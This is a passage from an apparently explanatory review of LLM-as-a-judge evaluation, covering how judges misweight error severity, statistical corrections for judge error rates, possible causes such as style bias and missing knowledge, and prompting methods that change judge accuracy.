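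Comparing the rating from the judge, GPT-4o, with each clinician's gave 1,350 pairs. In 61 of them (4.5%), the clinician rated the potential for harm as high and the judge rated it lower. In 53 (3.9%), the reverse was true. In total, the judge and a clinician disagreed in 232 pairs, while two clinicians rating the same conversations disagreed in 229 of 1,350, so by this standard the judge was about as good as another clinician.

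The judge made the two kinds of serious error in similar numbers but at different rates. Clinicians gave 322 ratings of high potential for harm, and the judge underrated 61 of these cases (19%). They gave 868 of the two milder ratings, and the judge overrated 53 of these (6%). The judge was about three times as likely to underrate a harmful response as to overrate a milder one. Measured against the clinicians' consensus, the four judges in the study identified between 77% and 85% of the harmful cases.

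GPT-4o gave a harsher rating than the consensus 25 times and a milder one 25 times, but its tendency also varied by dimension. It was harsher 10 times and milder 4 times on guiding users to human help, but milder 12 times and harsher 9 times on respecting the limits of AI. These counts are small, but the gap on one specific harm was large. In 10% of their ratings on respecting the limits of AI, clinicians chose "high potential for harm" because the chatbot had diagnosed the user with a mental health condition. The judge did so in 1%. It may have missed the diagnoses or classified them as harmless.

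The rating form is one plausible reason this judge matched its experts better than the German judges matched theirs. The form breaks the ratings into 30 defined items, and the most serious item that applies determines the rating for the dimension. This fixes in advance how serious most behaviours are, so the judge mainly has to decide whether they occurred. The clinicians still disagreed sharply at times, and their most common disagreement, in 63 pairs, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

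### Failures that the judge noted and the system ignored

A judge's assessment can also fail to affect the final decision. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined a chatbot that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An LLM judge scored each test conversation on three criteria: understanding the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation. It could also note a suspected bug. A separate gate then passed or failed the conversation.

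A human reviewer found nine recurring problems in one batch of conversations, and the gate had caught two of them. In another batch, of 100 conversations, the reviewer confirmed 23 defects, but the gate had passed every conversation. The defects included mistakes about what was in the customer's basket and whether the customer had confirmed the order.

The judge had detected many such problems. It wrote notes on 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of the notes described a fault in the confirmation step or the basket. The rubric had no category for either, so the judge recorded 113 of the 114 as problems of brand voice. In one test, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy and then told the chatbot to confirm the order anyway. The rubric had no category for safety failures either, so the judge also recorded conversations of this kind under brand voice.

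Even a correct category would not have changed the result, because the gate didn't use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed rule. The "one in five" in the title therefore measures the gate's performance and is poor evidence of how many defects an LLM judge can find. The notes are inconclusive too, because they flag 57% of the conversations, while two people who independently checked a sample of 80 found defects in 15 and 9. Unless those people missed many defects, many of the notes were false alarms.

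### Correcting a failure rate for the judge's errors

If we know how often a judge errs, we can estimate the true failure rate from the rate it reports. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for this in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to LLM judges. The formula requires a sample that people have labelled, which is used to measure the share of faulty texts that the judge fails (the catch rate) and the share of sound texts that it fails (the false-alarm rate).

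Suppose a judge has a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 100 of 1,000 texts are faulty. It fails 80 faulty texts and 45 sound ones, so it reports a failure rate of 12.5%. To work backwards, we first subtract the 5% that the judge would fail even if every text were sound. That leaves 7.5%. Each faulty text adds 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 of a failure on average, and 7.5% ÷ 0.75 gives the true rate of 10%. In general:

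true failure rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Correcting for a judge's errors changes some results more than others, depending on how common the thing being counted is. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether two reviewers had made the same criticism of a scientific paper. It recognised 87.1% of the matching pairs and wrongly matched 3.2% of the others. At those error rates, a reported share of 20% stays at 20% after correction, but a reported 5% falls to about 2%, because most of the reported matches are wrong.

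If a judge misses most faults, the correction to its reported failure rate is large and uncertain. Zhang and colleagues consider a gate that fails 10% of conversations and catches a fifth of the faulty ones. If it never raises a false alarm, the true failure rate is 50%. If it wrongly fails 5% of sound conversations, the true rate is 33%. They present these figures as an illustration because they hadn't measured the false-alarm rate, and their catch rate counted recurring problems rather than single conversations.

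When the gate passes everything, as it did with the 23 defects, no correction can recover the missed faults from its results. The formula gives zero, or a negative number if we assume any false alarms.

Small samples can also produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether items recommended by language models were in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, the researchers had only three labelled examples of items that weren't in it, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

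### Why a single correction fails

The formula treats all faulty texts alike, although a judge may catch minor errors far more often than critical ones. For example, a hypothetical judge fails 90% of texts with only minor errors, 50% of texts with a critical error and 5% of sound texts. In the labelled sample, 80 of every 100 faulty texts have only minor errors and 20 have a critical one. The judge catches 72 of the 80 and 10 of the 20, so its overall catch rate is 82%.

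We then use this judge and this catch rate to compare two models. Each writes 1,000 texts, of which 100 are faulty.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with only minor errors | 90 | 40 |
| Texts with a critical error | 10 | 60 |
| Faulty texts the judge fails | 86 | 66 |
| Sound texts the judge fails | 45 | 45 |
| Reported failure rate | 13.1% | 11.1% |
| Corrected failure rate | 10.5% | 7.9% |
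| True failure rate | 10% | 10% |

Model B makes six times as many critical errors as model A, but it looks better both before and after the correction. A developer who turned model A into model B would therefore think they had improved it.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies the general problem of using one correction for two models. The correction divides by *J*, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, so any mistake in the assumed rates grows by a factor of 1/*J*. A mistake of one percentage point becomes 1.3 points when *J* is .77, as in the invented example, and 5.5 points when *J* is .18.

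A real judge's *J* can differ this much depending on which model's answers it grades. When Gemma 4 31B graded answers to biology questions, its *J* was .53 for answers by Qwen 2.5 and .18 for answers by Gemma 3. In one of Fiedler's tests, applying the same correction to both models identified the wrong one as more accurate, with high confidence. In simulations with a large enough difference in *J*, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the uncorrected one. Fiedler didn't examine severity, but *J* can differ in this way when the two models make different mixes of minor and critical errors.

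Measuring the catch rate separately for each model, 86% for model A and 66% for model B, would fix the totals in the example, and both corrected rates would be 10%. The developer still wouldn't learn that model B is far more dangerous. Pass/fail verdicts can't show this because different mixes of errors can produce the same number of failures. For example, the judge would also fail 131 texts in 1,000 if 180 contained a critical error and none contained a minor one.

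### Misses and false alarms at each level

The judge therefore has to label severity, and an audit has to show what happens to texts at each level. For the invented judge, the report might look like this:

| Experts' label | Judge passes | Judge says minor | Judge says critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| Minor error | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Critical error | 50% | 20% | 30% |

The bottom row separates critical errors that the judge misses from those it catches but rates as less serious. The top row separates mild false alarms from those serious enough to block a sound text. Metzger's comparisons of judges on Pali translations already include such counts.

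With these rates we can recover the mix of errors. The judge labels 80 of model B's texts minor and 31 critical. If *m* is the number of texts with only minor errors and *c* the number with a critical one, then:

80 = 0.04 × (1,000 − *m* − *c*) + 0.80*m* + 0.20*c*

31 = 0.01 × (1,000 − *m* − *c*) + 0.10*m* + 0.30*c*

The solution, *m* = 40 and *c* = 60, is correct. Counting the judge's critical labels would have given 21 for model A and 31 for model B, so a sixfold difference in critical errors would have looked like a difference of about 50%.

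The method works only if the rates are the same for both models and the labelled sample contains enough critical errors to measure them. If a judge misses 10 of 20 critical errors, its true miss rate could plausibly be from 30% to 70%. Even if it misses none of the 20, the true rate could be as high as 14%. Showing that a judge misses fewer than 5% of critical errors requires testing it on about 60 and finding that it catches them all.

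Few audits will find 60 critical errors in a random sample, so researchers may have to search for more or plant them. This doesn't distort the miss rate as long as the extra errors are as hard to find as natural ones. They can't search only the texts that the judge failed, because the errors it missed are all in the texts it passed. They also need a random sample to measure how common each level is in ordinary use.

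An audit should also explain how it combined the experts' labels, because the choice can greatly change the result. The German audit counted a section as faulty if either of two oncologists marked a major or critical error, which gives the judge more errors to miss than a rule requiring both to mark one. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority in only 51%.

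## Why do judges give the wrong weight to errors?

LLM judges probably give the wrong weight to errors for several reasons at once. Two have the clearest evidence. Judges mark essays down for informal wording even when the prompt tells them not to, and they often lack the facts that would show whether a difference matters. Other suggested reasons are that prompts leave out the consequences of an error, that asking a judge to look for errors makes it too ready to find them, and that judges follow the wording of a criterion but miss its purpose.

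Each explanation makes a prediction that an experiment could contradict:

| Proposed cause | What we should see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt omits the consequences of errors | Severity labels improve when the prompt explains what the text is for | Judges that know the purpose still misjudge severity |
| The judge lacks expert knowledge | Stronger models and added facts help | Misweighting persists where no expertise is needed |
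| Asking for errors lowers the threshold | The same judge marks more errors, and rates them higher, when the prompt asks for errors | Judges with such a prompt are no stricter than experts |
| The judge follows a criterion's wording and misses its purpose | Harmless breaches cost too much, and empty compliance costs too little | Judges disregard explicit wording |
| Visible features have a weight of their own | Changing only the style changes the grade | The grade stays the same |

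### Consequences missing from the prompt

A judge can't know what an error should cost unless it knows what the text is for, and many prompts ask only about quality.

Human graders often know more about the standard than the written criteria contain. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three inexpensive LLM judges on texts that people had already rated. One set was 258 essays by learners of English, rated on six criteria with five levels each. Trained human raters placed 36.3% of their ratings in the top two levels, while no LLM judge placed more than 4.2% there.

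Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the human raters shared conventions, missing from the written criteria, about how good an essay must be for each level. They call this explanation exploratory because they inferred the conventions from the judges' mistakes. Part of the gap also comes from rounding, since nearly half of the human ratings fell midway between two levels and the researchers rounded them up.

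Perplexity's Decider, a model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, is an exception. Using the same criteria, it gave the human rating 51.0% of the time, about as often as the human raters matched one another (51.4%). Either the criteria were sufficient for this model, or it had learned similar conventions in training.

Adding context to the prompt has had mixed results. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) gave six GPT and Llama models the writer's grade level. Agreement with human marks sometimes improved a little, but not consistently. This is a weak test, since a grade level doesn't specify how heavily to penalize a spelling mistake.

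Lu and colleagues ran a stronger experiment in radiology. Their prompt defined an error's severity by its effect on clinical decisions, but most of the judges still overreacted to harmless changes. So leaving the consequences out of the prompt can't be the whole explanation, although a one-sentence definition conveys much less than a radiologist knows.

Detailed standards may still help. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that LLMs scored Estonian exam essays about as accurately as human raters. The grading procedure was built around the exam's rubric, and people were responsible for the final decisions. This result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't show that detailed standards made the difference, because the essays and models also differ from those in the less successful studies.

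### Knowledge the judge lacks

A judge might know that a doctor will use a report to choose a treatment but lack the medical knowledge to tell which differences affect that choice.

Feng and colleagues' experiment on factual questions supports this explanation most directly, because judges gave the same correct answers much higher scores once they had the relevant facts. The evidence from proofs also supports it, since o3 gave too many marks mainly on problems it couldn't solve itself.

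If ignorance were the main cause, however, stronger models should weigh errors much better. On one set of school essays, Mathew and colleagues found no steady improvement. The marks of two human raters correlated at .72. The models' marks correlated with the first rater's as follows:

| Model family | Oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama 2: .54 | Llama 3: .57 | Llama 4: .47 |
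| GPT | GPT-3.5: .12 | GPT-4.1: .42 | GPT-5 mini: .34 |

GPT-5 mini is a small model, so the last step in the GPT row may reflect model size as well as generation. Judging a spelling mistake in a school essay also takes no specialist knowledge, but these models seemed to penalise such mistakes too heavily.

Rao and Callison-Burch found that more expensive models repeat the mistakes of cheaper ones. They examined 84 ratings on which Jev, another model that chooses among fixed answers, was confident but disagreed with the human label. The three inexpensive LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, and more expensive models from the same companies did so 94.8% of the time. If the judges' errors were independent, the figure would be about half. But two of the three expensive models were older than their cheaper counterparts. The human raters also disagreed with one another on most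 of these items, so some of the "errors" are debatable.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's results in radiology are harder to explain by a lack of medical knowledge. The model became much less tolerant of harmless changes when Lu and colleagues split the task into two prompts, although its medical knowledge was the same.

### Does asking for errors create them?

A prompt that asks for a list of errors implies that there are some. A judge may then list doubtful cases, and may call a minor flaw an error because the prompt offers no other place to record it.

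Instructions can make a judge too strict, as Habibullah and colleagues' strict exam prompt did. Even an ordinary grading prompt can do this. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) noticed during preliminary grading that their basic prompt sometimes led to harsh deductions and missed valid partial reasoning, so they added a more liberal grading policy. Neither study tested the narrower claim that merely asking for errors lowers a judge's threshold for flagging them.

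Asking for errors doesn't make every judge inflate their severity. Translation judges are prompted this way, and GPT-4o marked far more errors than human annotators did, but GPT-4.1 gave serious ratings slightly less often than a human expert.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models with the human reviewers of 898 papers submitted to two AI conferences. The researchers prompted the models to assess six aspects of each paper, including clarity and reproducibility (whether other researchers could repeat the work from what the paper provides). The researchers then sorted the weaknesses that models and people listed into the same six categories.

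Five models devoted a larger share of their criticisms to reproducibility than people did, by 8 to 13 percentage points. The gap was largest for GPT-4.1 mini, at 13.1 points. Nearly all the models devoted a smaller share to clarity than people did, and GPT-5 mini's was 20.4 points smaller. Since the shares add up to 100%, a smaller share for clarity makes the combined share of the other categories larger.

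The prompt may have encouraged comments on reproducibility by naming it. But it also named clarity, so naming alone can't explain why the models overused the reproducibility category and neglected clarity. Models may also have less trouble than people following a badly organised paper, and so have less reason to criticise its clarity.

These shares also don't show how much each weakness affected the rating, because a judge can mention a fault often and deduct little for it. Llama 3.3 70B's share of criticisms about reproducibility was 11.2 percentage points above the human share, yet its ratings were 1.5 to 2.4 points higher than people's on a ten-point scale.

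Researchers could test this directly by giving a judge the same texts with two prompts, one to list errors and the other to decide whether the text is fit for its purpose. Both prompts would need the same definitions of severity. If asking for a list of errors is the problem, the judge should fail more texts with no serious errors under the first prompt.

### Following the words of a criterion

Suppose a rubric fails any answer that makes a false claim about a certain drug. A patient asks about the drug, and a chatbot describes a different one by mistake. The answer makes no false claim about the first drug, so a judge that follows the rubric's wording passes it. An expert would fail it because the patient could act on the wrong information.

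A literal judge can be expected to penalise harmless breaches of the wording and reward texts that satisfy the wording but achieve nothing. Mathew and colleagues describe this pattern in school essays on which models and people disagreed strongly. The models often gave higher marks than people did to short, thin essays, with feedback that the essays addressed the question. They also gave lower marks than people did to well-developed essays with small language errors. Every essay with the top human mark contained at least one error that an automatic checker could find, most often in spelling.

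The University of Georgia's *AI may speed up the grading process for teachers* (2025) describes a similar weakness in Mixtral, now an old model. When Mixtral graded middle-school students' answers about how heat affects the motion of particles, it often judged that a student understood the topic because the answer contained certain keywords. In a more striking case, Kimi K2.5 gave the cupcake proof almost no marks at first, then full marks after seeing a marking scheme.

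But random error could produce much of the pattern in the essays. Suppose a judge's marks have the same average and spread as the human marks and correlate with them at .57, as Llama 3's did. If the relationship is linear, the judge will place essays that a human rater put two standard deviations above average only 0.57 × 2 = 1.14 above, on average. It will rate essays two standard deviations below average too high by the same amount. This could happen even if the judge gave spelling the right weight. A second human rater, whose marks correlated with the first's at .72, would still place the best essays only 1.44 standard deviations above average.

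Studies of essay grading often find that marks drift towards the middle. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) cites earlier work in which models marked weak psychology essays more generously than instructors did, and strong ones more harshly. To tell literal reading from random error, researchers would have to compare essays that deserve the same mark but contain different numbers of small mistakes. Mathew and colleagues say that current datasets can't be used to test whether human raters forgive such mistakes when the argument is good.

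### Estimating a judge's implicit weights

Judges may also respond to features that nobody asked them to grade, such as length or formatting. An implicit weight measures how strongly a feature predicts a judge's verdicts. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, estimated these weights for 21 judges using 50,013 pairs of responses. Their method works like this:

1. The judge chooses the better response, A or B.
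2. In separate prompts, the judge says which response has more of each of 87 attributes, such as correctness, warmth or verbosity. It answers twice, with the order of the responses reversed the second time.
3. An attribute counts as +1 if both answers favour A, −1 if both favour B and 0 otherwise.
4. A logistic regression finds the weights that best predict the judge's choices from these numbers.

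The regression adds up the attributes and converts the total into a probability:

*z* = *b* + *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*₈₇*d*₈₇

probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*))

Each *d* is the comparison on one attribute, *w* is its weight, and *b* allows for a general preference for A or B. For example, when the analysis used the judges' majority opinion on each attribute, Gemma 4 31B had a weight of 0.52 for following instructions and 0.33 for the correctness of the final answer. Suppose A follows the instructions better, B has the more correct answer, and nothing else differs. Ignoring *b*, the total is 0.52 − 0.33 = 0.19, which gives a 55% chance that the judge prefers A, the less correct response.

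To compare judges, Cao and colleagues rescaled each judge's weights so that their average size was 1. The average sizes across all 21 judges suggest that style matters less than substance:

| Attribute | Average size of weight |
|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 5.37 |
| Correctness of the final answer | 3.94 |
| Following instructions | 2.28 |
| Empathy | 1.62 |
| Factual accuracy | 1.15 |
| Verbosity | 0.80 |
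| Formatting | 0.41 |

Individual judges can differ sharply from these averages. In the majority-opinion version, Mistral Small 24B gave its largest positive weight to formatting, though it ran with an extra system prompt. Gemma 3 27B gave empathy more weight than correctness.

When two judges in the study chose different winners, they still agreed on 83.6% of the attribute comparisons that both had answered consistently. For factual accuracy, they agreed on only 64.2%, compared with about 50% from guessing. Some disagreements that look like different priorities may therefore come from different beliefs about the facts, which supports the explanation that judges lack knowledge.

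The method is seriously limited for studying severity because each comparison records which response is more correct but not by how much. A misplaced comma in a formula and a fatal dose both count as one point against correctness, so a judge that gives correctness a large weight could still treat the two errors alike.

### How much do the stated criteria explain?

When a judge scores a text on several criteria and also gives an overall verdict, we can check whether the scores account for the verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, call this "schematic adherence". They asked four judges to compare responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then give an overall preference. A regression predicted the overall preference from the five scores. The researchers tried both a simple weighted sum and a formula that allowed the criteria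 to interact, and kept the better result:

adherence = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors ÷ sum of squared differences from the average verdict)

An adherence of 1 means that the five scores fully predict the overall verdict. An adherence of 0 means that they predict it no better than the average verdict does. The unexplained share is 1 minus the adherence:

| Judge | Unexplained share of the overall verdict |
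|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | about 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87% to 91% |

All four judges are now old models. The unexplained share could reflect unlisted features such as length, but it could also have more innocent causes. Judges were told to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject. Because the regression uses one formula for every question, a judge that sensibly gave safety more weight in medicine than in poetry would seem less consistent. Random variation would also count as unexplained, as would cases where a program couldn't parse the judge's answer and recorded no preference.

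High adherence doesn't prove good judgement either, because a judge that consistently based nearly its whole verdict on style would have an adherence close to 1. Feuer and colleagues also found that rank correlations between the criteria were often above .93. When criteria are this strongly correlated, a regression can't reliably separate their contributions.

### Why a weight doesn't prove a cause

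A regression can give a positive weight to a feature that doesn't affect the judge's choices. Suppose a judge chooses only by correctness. In each of 100 pairs, one answer is slightly more correct, but the attribute comparison records a tie on correctness. The more correct answer is also the longer one in 70 pairs, so the judge picks the longer answer 70 times and the regression gives length a positive weight.

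The opposite mistake is also possible. Cao and colleagues' list includes verbosity, elaboration, detail, depth and breadth, which often go together. If a judge prefers long answers, the regression may divide that preference among all five, making each weight look small. A judge may also call a response more accurate because it already prefers that response, in which case the preference explains the attribute score rather than the reverse. Cao and colleagues say their weights describe a judge's behaviour, not its internal computation.

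To show that a feature changes the grade, researchers have to change only that feature. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote good answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer three times, once with grammar errors, once in informal language and once imitating a non-native speaker. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded every version from 1 to 10, with instructions in the prompt not to penalise grammar, spelling, style or informal language.

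| Change to the essay | Average loss, Llama | Average loss, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The same changes made little difference in mathematics and programming. Both models gave nearly perfect scores to most mathematics answers, perhaps because a correct result is easy to recognise however the student explains it. When grading essays, the judges went against an explicit instruction, which is also evidence that they don't simply follow the wording of a prompt.

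The experiment used only 20 essay questions, and neither model is recent. It is also hard to make an argument informal without making it less precise. The human scores applied to the questions, not to each rewritten answer, so we don't know whether a person with the same instructions would also have deducted points.

### A scoring system that ignored bad spelling

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a system that scores how students would handle difficult situations, such as a dispute within a project team. They randomly replaced, deleted or inserted characters in 545 responses and scored them again on a scale from 1 to 5.

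| Chance that each character is altered | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.11 |
| 10% | 3.21 |
| 20% | 3.08 |
| 30% | 2.98 |
| 35% | 2.80 |
| 40% | 2.24 |
| 50% | 1.70 |

At 30%, a person can barely read the text, but the average score fell by only 0.13. Length didn't help either, as the average score dropped to 2.82 when the researchers pasted in a second copy of each response.

This shows that LLM-based grading need not depend on surface features. But Walsh and Ivan designed their system to ignore writing quality. They used GPT-5 models to look for signs of skills such as collaboration, and a separate regression, fitted to human ratings, to turn these findings into a score. An LLM that chooses the whole mark itself could behave differently. The result also does not contradict Jadhav and colleagues' main finding, since informal language lowered scores the most in their experiment and grammar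 errors the least.

### Which causes have the most support?

The influence of visible features is the best-supported explanation, at least for essays, because Jadhav and colleagues changed the style directly and both models gave lower marks. This influence could help explain leniency as well as harshness, since polished presentation hid the fundamental error in many of the proofs that judges overrated. Missing knowledge is the next best-supported explanation. The facts that Feng and colleagues added had a large effect, but they tested this on a small set of short answers, and stronger models don't consistently weigh errors better.

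Literal reading ranks third. The cupcake proof is a clear example, but random error can explain much of the evidence from essays. Missing consequences are a plausible cause, but researchers have rarely tested them alone, and clear definitions didn't prevent overreaction in radiology. The idea that asking for errors lowers the threshold has the least support, because the studies of strict prompts changed other things besides the request to look for errors. This order reflects how well researchers have tested each cause, so a poorly tested one could still have a large effect.

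An experiment on the radiology pairs could test whether judges give errors the wrong weight because they aren't told how the report will be used or because they lack medical knowledge. The same judge would grade all 400 pairs with three prompts. The first would ask only whether the changed report is acceptable. The second would add that a doctor will use the report to choose a treatment. The third would also supply relevant medical facts, such as the safe range of positions for a breathing tube. These facts must not reveal whether a particular change is harmless.

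| Prompt | If the judge lacks only the purpose | If the judge lacks medical knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Report alone | Many harmless changes rejected | Many harmless changes rejected |
| Purpose added | Fewer rejected | Little improvement |
| Purpose and facts added | Little further improvement | Fewer rejected |

The judge would also have to keep catching the 200 dangerous changes, because it would reject fewer harmless changes even if the prompt only made it more lenient.

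## Can prompting or training teach a judge what is serious?

Prompting and training can partly teach a judge what is serious. Two well-chosen worked examples helped translation judges find many more serious errors, and further training made two small radiology judges better at telling dangerous changes from harmless ones. Discarding errors the judge rated as mild, or having it rate each difference in a separate call, mainly changed how strict it was.

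A new prompt or training method clearly improves judgement if the judge then catches more serious errors and raises fewer false alarms. If the judge catches more of these errors but also raises more false alarms, it may only have become stricter.

### A finer scale with a cut-off

When Wang and colleagues let GPT-4o choose only between "major" and "minor", it marked far more errors as major than human annotators did. They then asked it to rate severity from 1 to 5 and counted 4 and 5 as major. In one version they counted 1 to 3 as minor, and in another they counted only 3 as minor and discarded errors rated 1 or 2.

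| Method | Major errors per segment | Minor errors per segment | Points deducted per segment | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Major" or "minor" | 1.31 | 1.97 | 8.5 | .485 |
| Scale of 1 to 5 | 0.39 | 2.28 | 4.2 | .492 |
| Scale of 1 to 5, with 1 and 2 discarded | 0.39 | 1.00 | 2.9 | .504 |
| Human annotators | 0.34 | 1.25 | 2.9 | |

Major errors fell from 1,256 in 957 segments to 367 in 942. They were already that rare before the researchers discarded anything, so the cut-off didn't cause the drop. The cut-off more than halved the number of minor errors, and GPT-4o's average deduction then matched the human one.

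The correlation rose by only .019, so GPT-4o became much less harsh without ranking the translations much better. Even that gain could be due to chance, and Wang and colleagues chose this cut-off because it worked best of those they tried.

The new prompt also added an explanation of each type of error and two examples, an omission and a comma splice. GPT-4o found no omissions with the old prompt but could find them with the new one, so we can't attribute the drop in major errors to the scale alone.

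GPT-4o's severity labels matched human labels more often, with the agreement score rising from .51 to .65 on the new scale and to .62 with the cut-off. But humans labeled about four in five errors minor, so a judge that labels errors minor more often will match them more often even if it is no better at telling minor errors from serious ones.

A cut-off also removes serious errors that the judge rated too low. In the English–Russian study by Popov and colleagues, discarding errors rated 1 or 2 would remove about 30% of the serious errors that GPT-5.2 found and 18% of those that GPT-5.4 found.

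Adding levels to a rating scale may not help. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) describes a scale with nine levels, from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. In a pilot study, a human rater reliably distinguished only six of them. The rater seldom used the half-point levels, and LLM judges used them even less.

### Definitions or worked examples?

Popov and colleagues compared three prompts that contained no annotated translations. The brief prompt gave the task, the severity scale and the output format. The full prompt added definitions of every error type and severity level. The third added short examples of faulty phrases to those definitions. A fourth set-up combined the brief prompt with two complete translations that experts had annotated.

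The first figure in each cell below is the share of errors the experts rated serious that the judge also found, whatever severity it gave them. The second is the share of errors the judge rated serious that matched an error the experts rated serious.

| Prompt | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 46.3% / 58.6% | 54.4% / 72.4% | 45.1% / 73.5% |
| Full definitions | 42.2% / 55.2% | 52.2% / 78.3% | 42.6% / 76.6% |
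| Definitions with short examples | 52.9% / 66.3% | 54.4% / 74.2% | 43.4% / 75.8% |
| Brief, with two annotated translations | 64.8% / 67.5% | 72.2% / 68.3% | 62.2% / 66.8% |

With full definitions, all three judges found slightly fewer serious errors than with the brief prompt. Adding short examples raised GPT-5.2 above its brief-prompt result, but not the other two. The annotated translations made the largest difference for every judge. GPT-5.2 found more of the serious errors and a larger share of its serious ratings were right, so it didn't just become stricter. The share of serious errors that Claude and Gemini found rose by 17 to 18 points, but the share of their serious ratings that were right fell by 4 to 7 points.

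Most of this gain is in detection. Popov and colleagues report how often judges underrated the errors they found, but only for the set-up with annotated translations, so we can't tell whether these examples reduced underrating. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 still underrated some serious errors when given the examples.

The examples have to be good. With examples from a public translation competition, GPT-5.2's overall score for finding errors (F1) fell to 37.0, from 39.3 with no annotated translations. Examples annotated by a single expert gave 38.8. The examples that helped came from 96 translations that linguists had annotated together, settling disagreements by discussion. The two in the final prompt covered about 85% of the error types and severity levels, and using three or four didn't improve the results further. Once the prompt included the two examples, adding full definitions made almost no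 difference.

The same English–Russian examples also helped the judge find serious errors in other language pairs. The share it found rose from 62.6% to 69.0% in Chinese–English and from 51.3% to 58.3% in English–German. But the judge also marked more words that the human annotators had not. For English–German the two effects nearly cancelled out, and F1 rose only from 38.9 to 39.2.

Pakull and colleagues ran a similar comparison in their audit of German hospital documents. One prompt added the written rules from the codebook used to train the human raters. Another added examples of judgements. Compared with a basic prompt, the effects were:

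| Task | Written rules | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary from 1 to 5 | Larger errors for every model | Smaller errors for most models |
| Choose between two summaries | More accurate for one model, less accurate for three | More accurate for all six models, clearly so for two |
| Find serious errors in patient letters | Four models found 7.5 to 10.2 points more, one found 9.8 points fewer | From 16.7 points more to 14.8 points fewer, depending on the model |

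No prompt improved any model's performance on all three tasks. Pakull and colleagues suggest that written rules override the meaning a model already attaches to a word such as "thorough", while examples refine that meaning, but they didn't test this. Examples may also just show the judge what marks experts usually give, which would reduce its average error without making it better at telling good summaries from bad ones. And the rules may have helped models find errors in the letters by making them more likely to flag anything, since the judge that found the most errors also raised many false alarms.

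Results from smaller judges are just as mixed. In *Who judges the judges?* (2026), three small judges checked texts for compliance, and five annotated examples per criterion raised their agreement by 5 to 12 points. A fourth judge gained nothing overall, because its agreement rose by 44 points on one criterion and fell by 30 on another. The test had only 44 usable cases, so these figures are very uncertain.

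Rewording a prompt can also fix one fault and leave the rest. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) examines a judge in a system that turns questions into database queries. Two reworded prompts each corrected 93 of 98 false alarms of one kind, and an explicit rubric corrected 87 of 96. Overall, the judge still agreed with people much less than a better model did.

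### Rating each difference in a separate call

If a judge finds errors and rates them in the same answer, the search may affect the ratings. Lu and colleagues therefore split the task in two. The first call listed every difference between the original X-ray report and the changed one. A separate call rated each difference as critical, significant or insignificant, using criteria for that type of difference.

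This made GPT-5.1 more tolerant of harmless changes and Claude Sonnet 4.5 much less so. To see whether a judge got better or only changed its strictness, we can use a measure from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions of this kind:

d′ = z(share of dangerous changes caught) − z(share of harmless changes rejected)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A judge that guesses has a d′ of 0 no matter how strict it is. With one call, GPT-5.1 caught 98.5% of the dangerous changes and rejected 57.5% of the harmless ones, so its d′ was 2.17 − 0.19 = 1.98. With separate calls, it caught 95.0% and rejected 30.5%, so its d′ was 1.64 + 0.51 = 2.15.

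The table gives the results for separate calls, with the change from a single call in brackets. The d′ values are calculated from the published rates.

| Judge | Dangerous changes caught | Harmless changes tolerated | d′, one call | d′, separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.0% (−3.5) | 69.5% (+27.0) | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% (+6.5) | 51.0% (−33.0) | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.0% (−29.0) | 79.5% (+22.0) | 1.7 | 1.2 |
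| Qwen3-Max | 96.5% (−0.5) | 45.0% (−8.5) | 2.0 | 1.7 |
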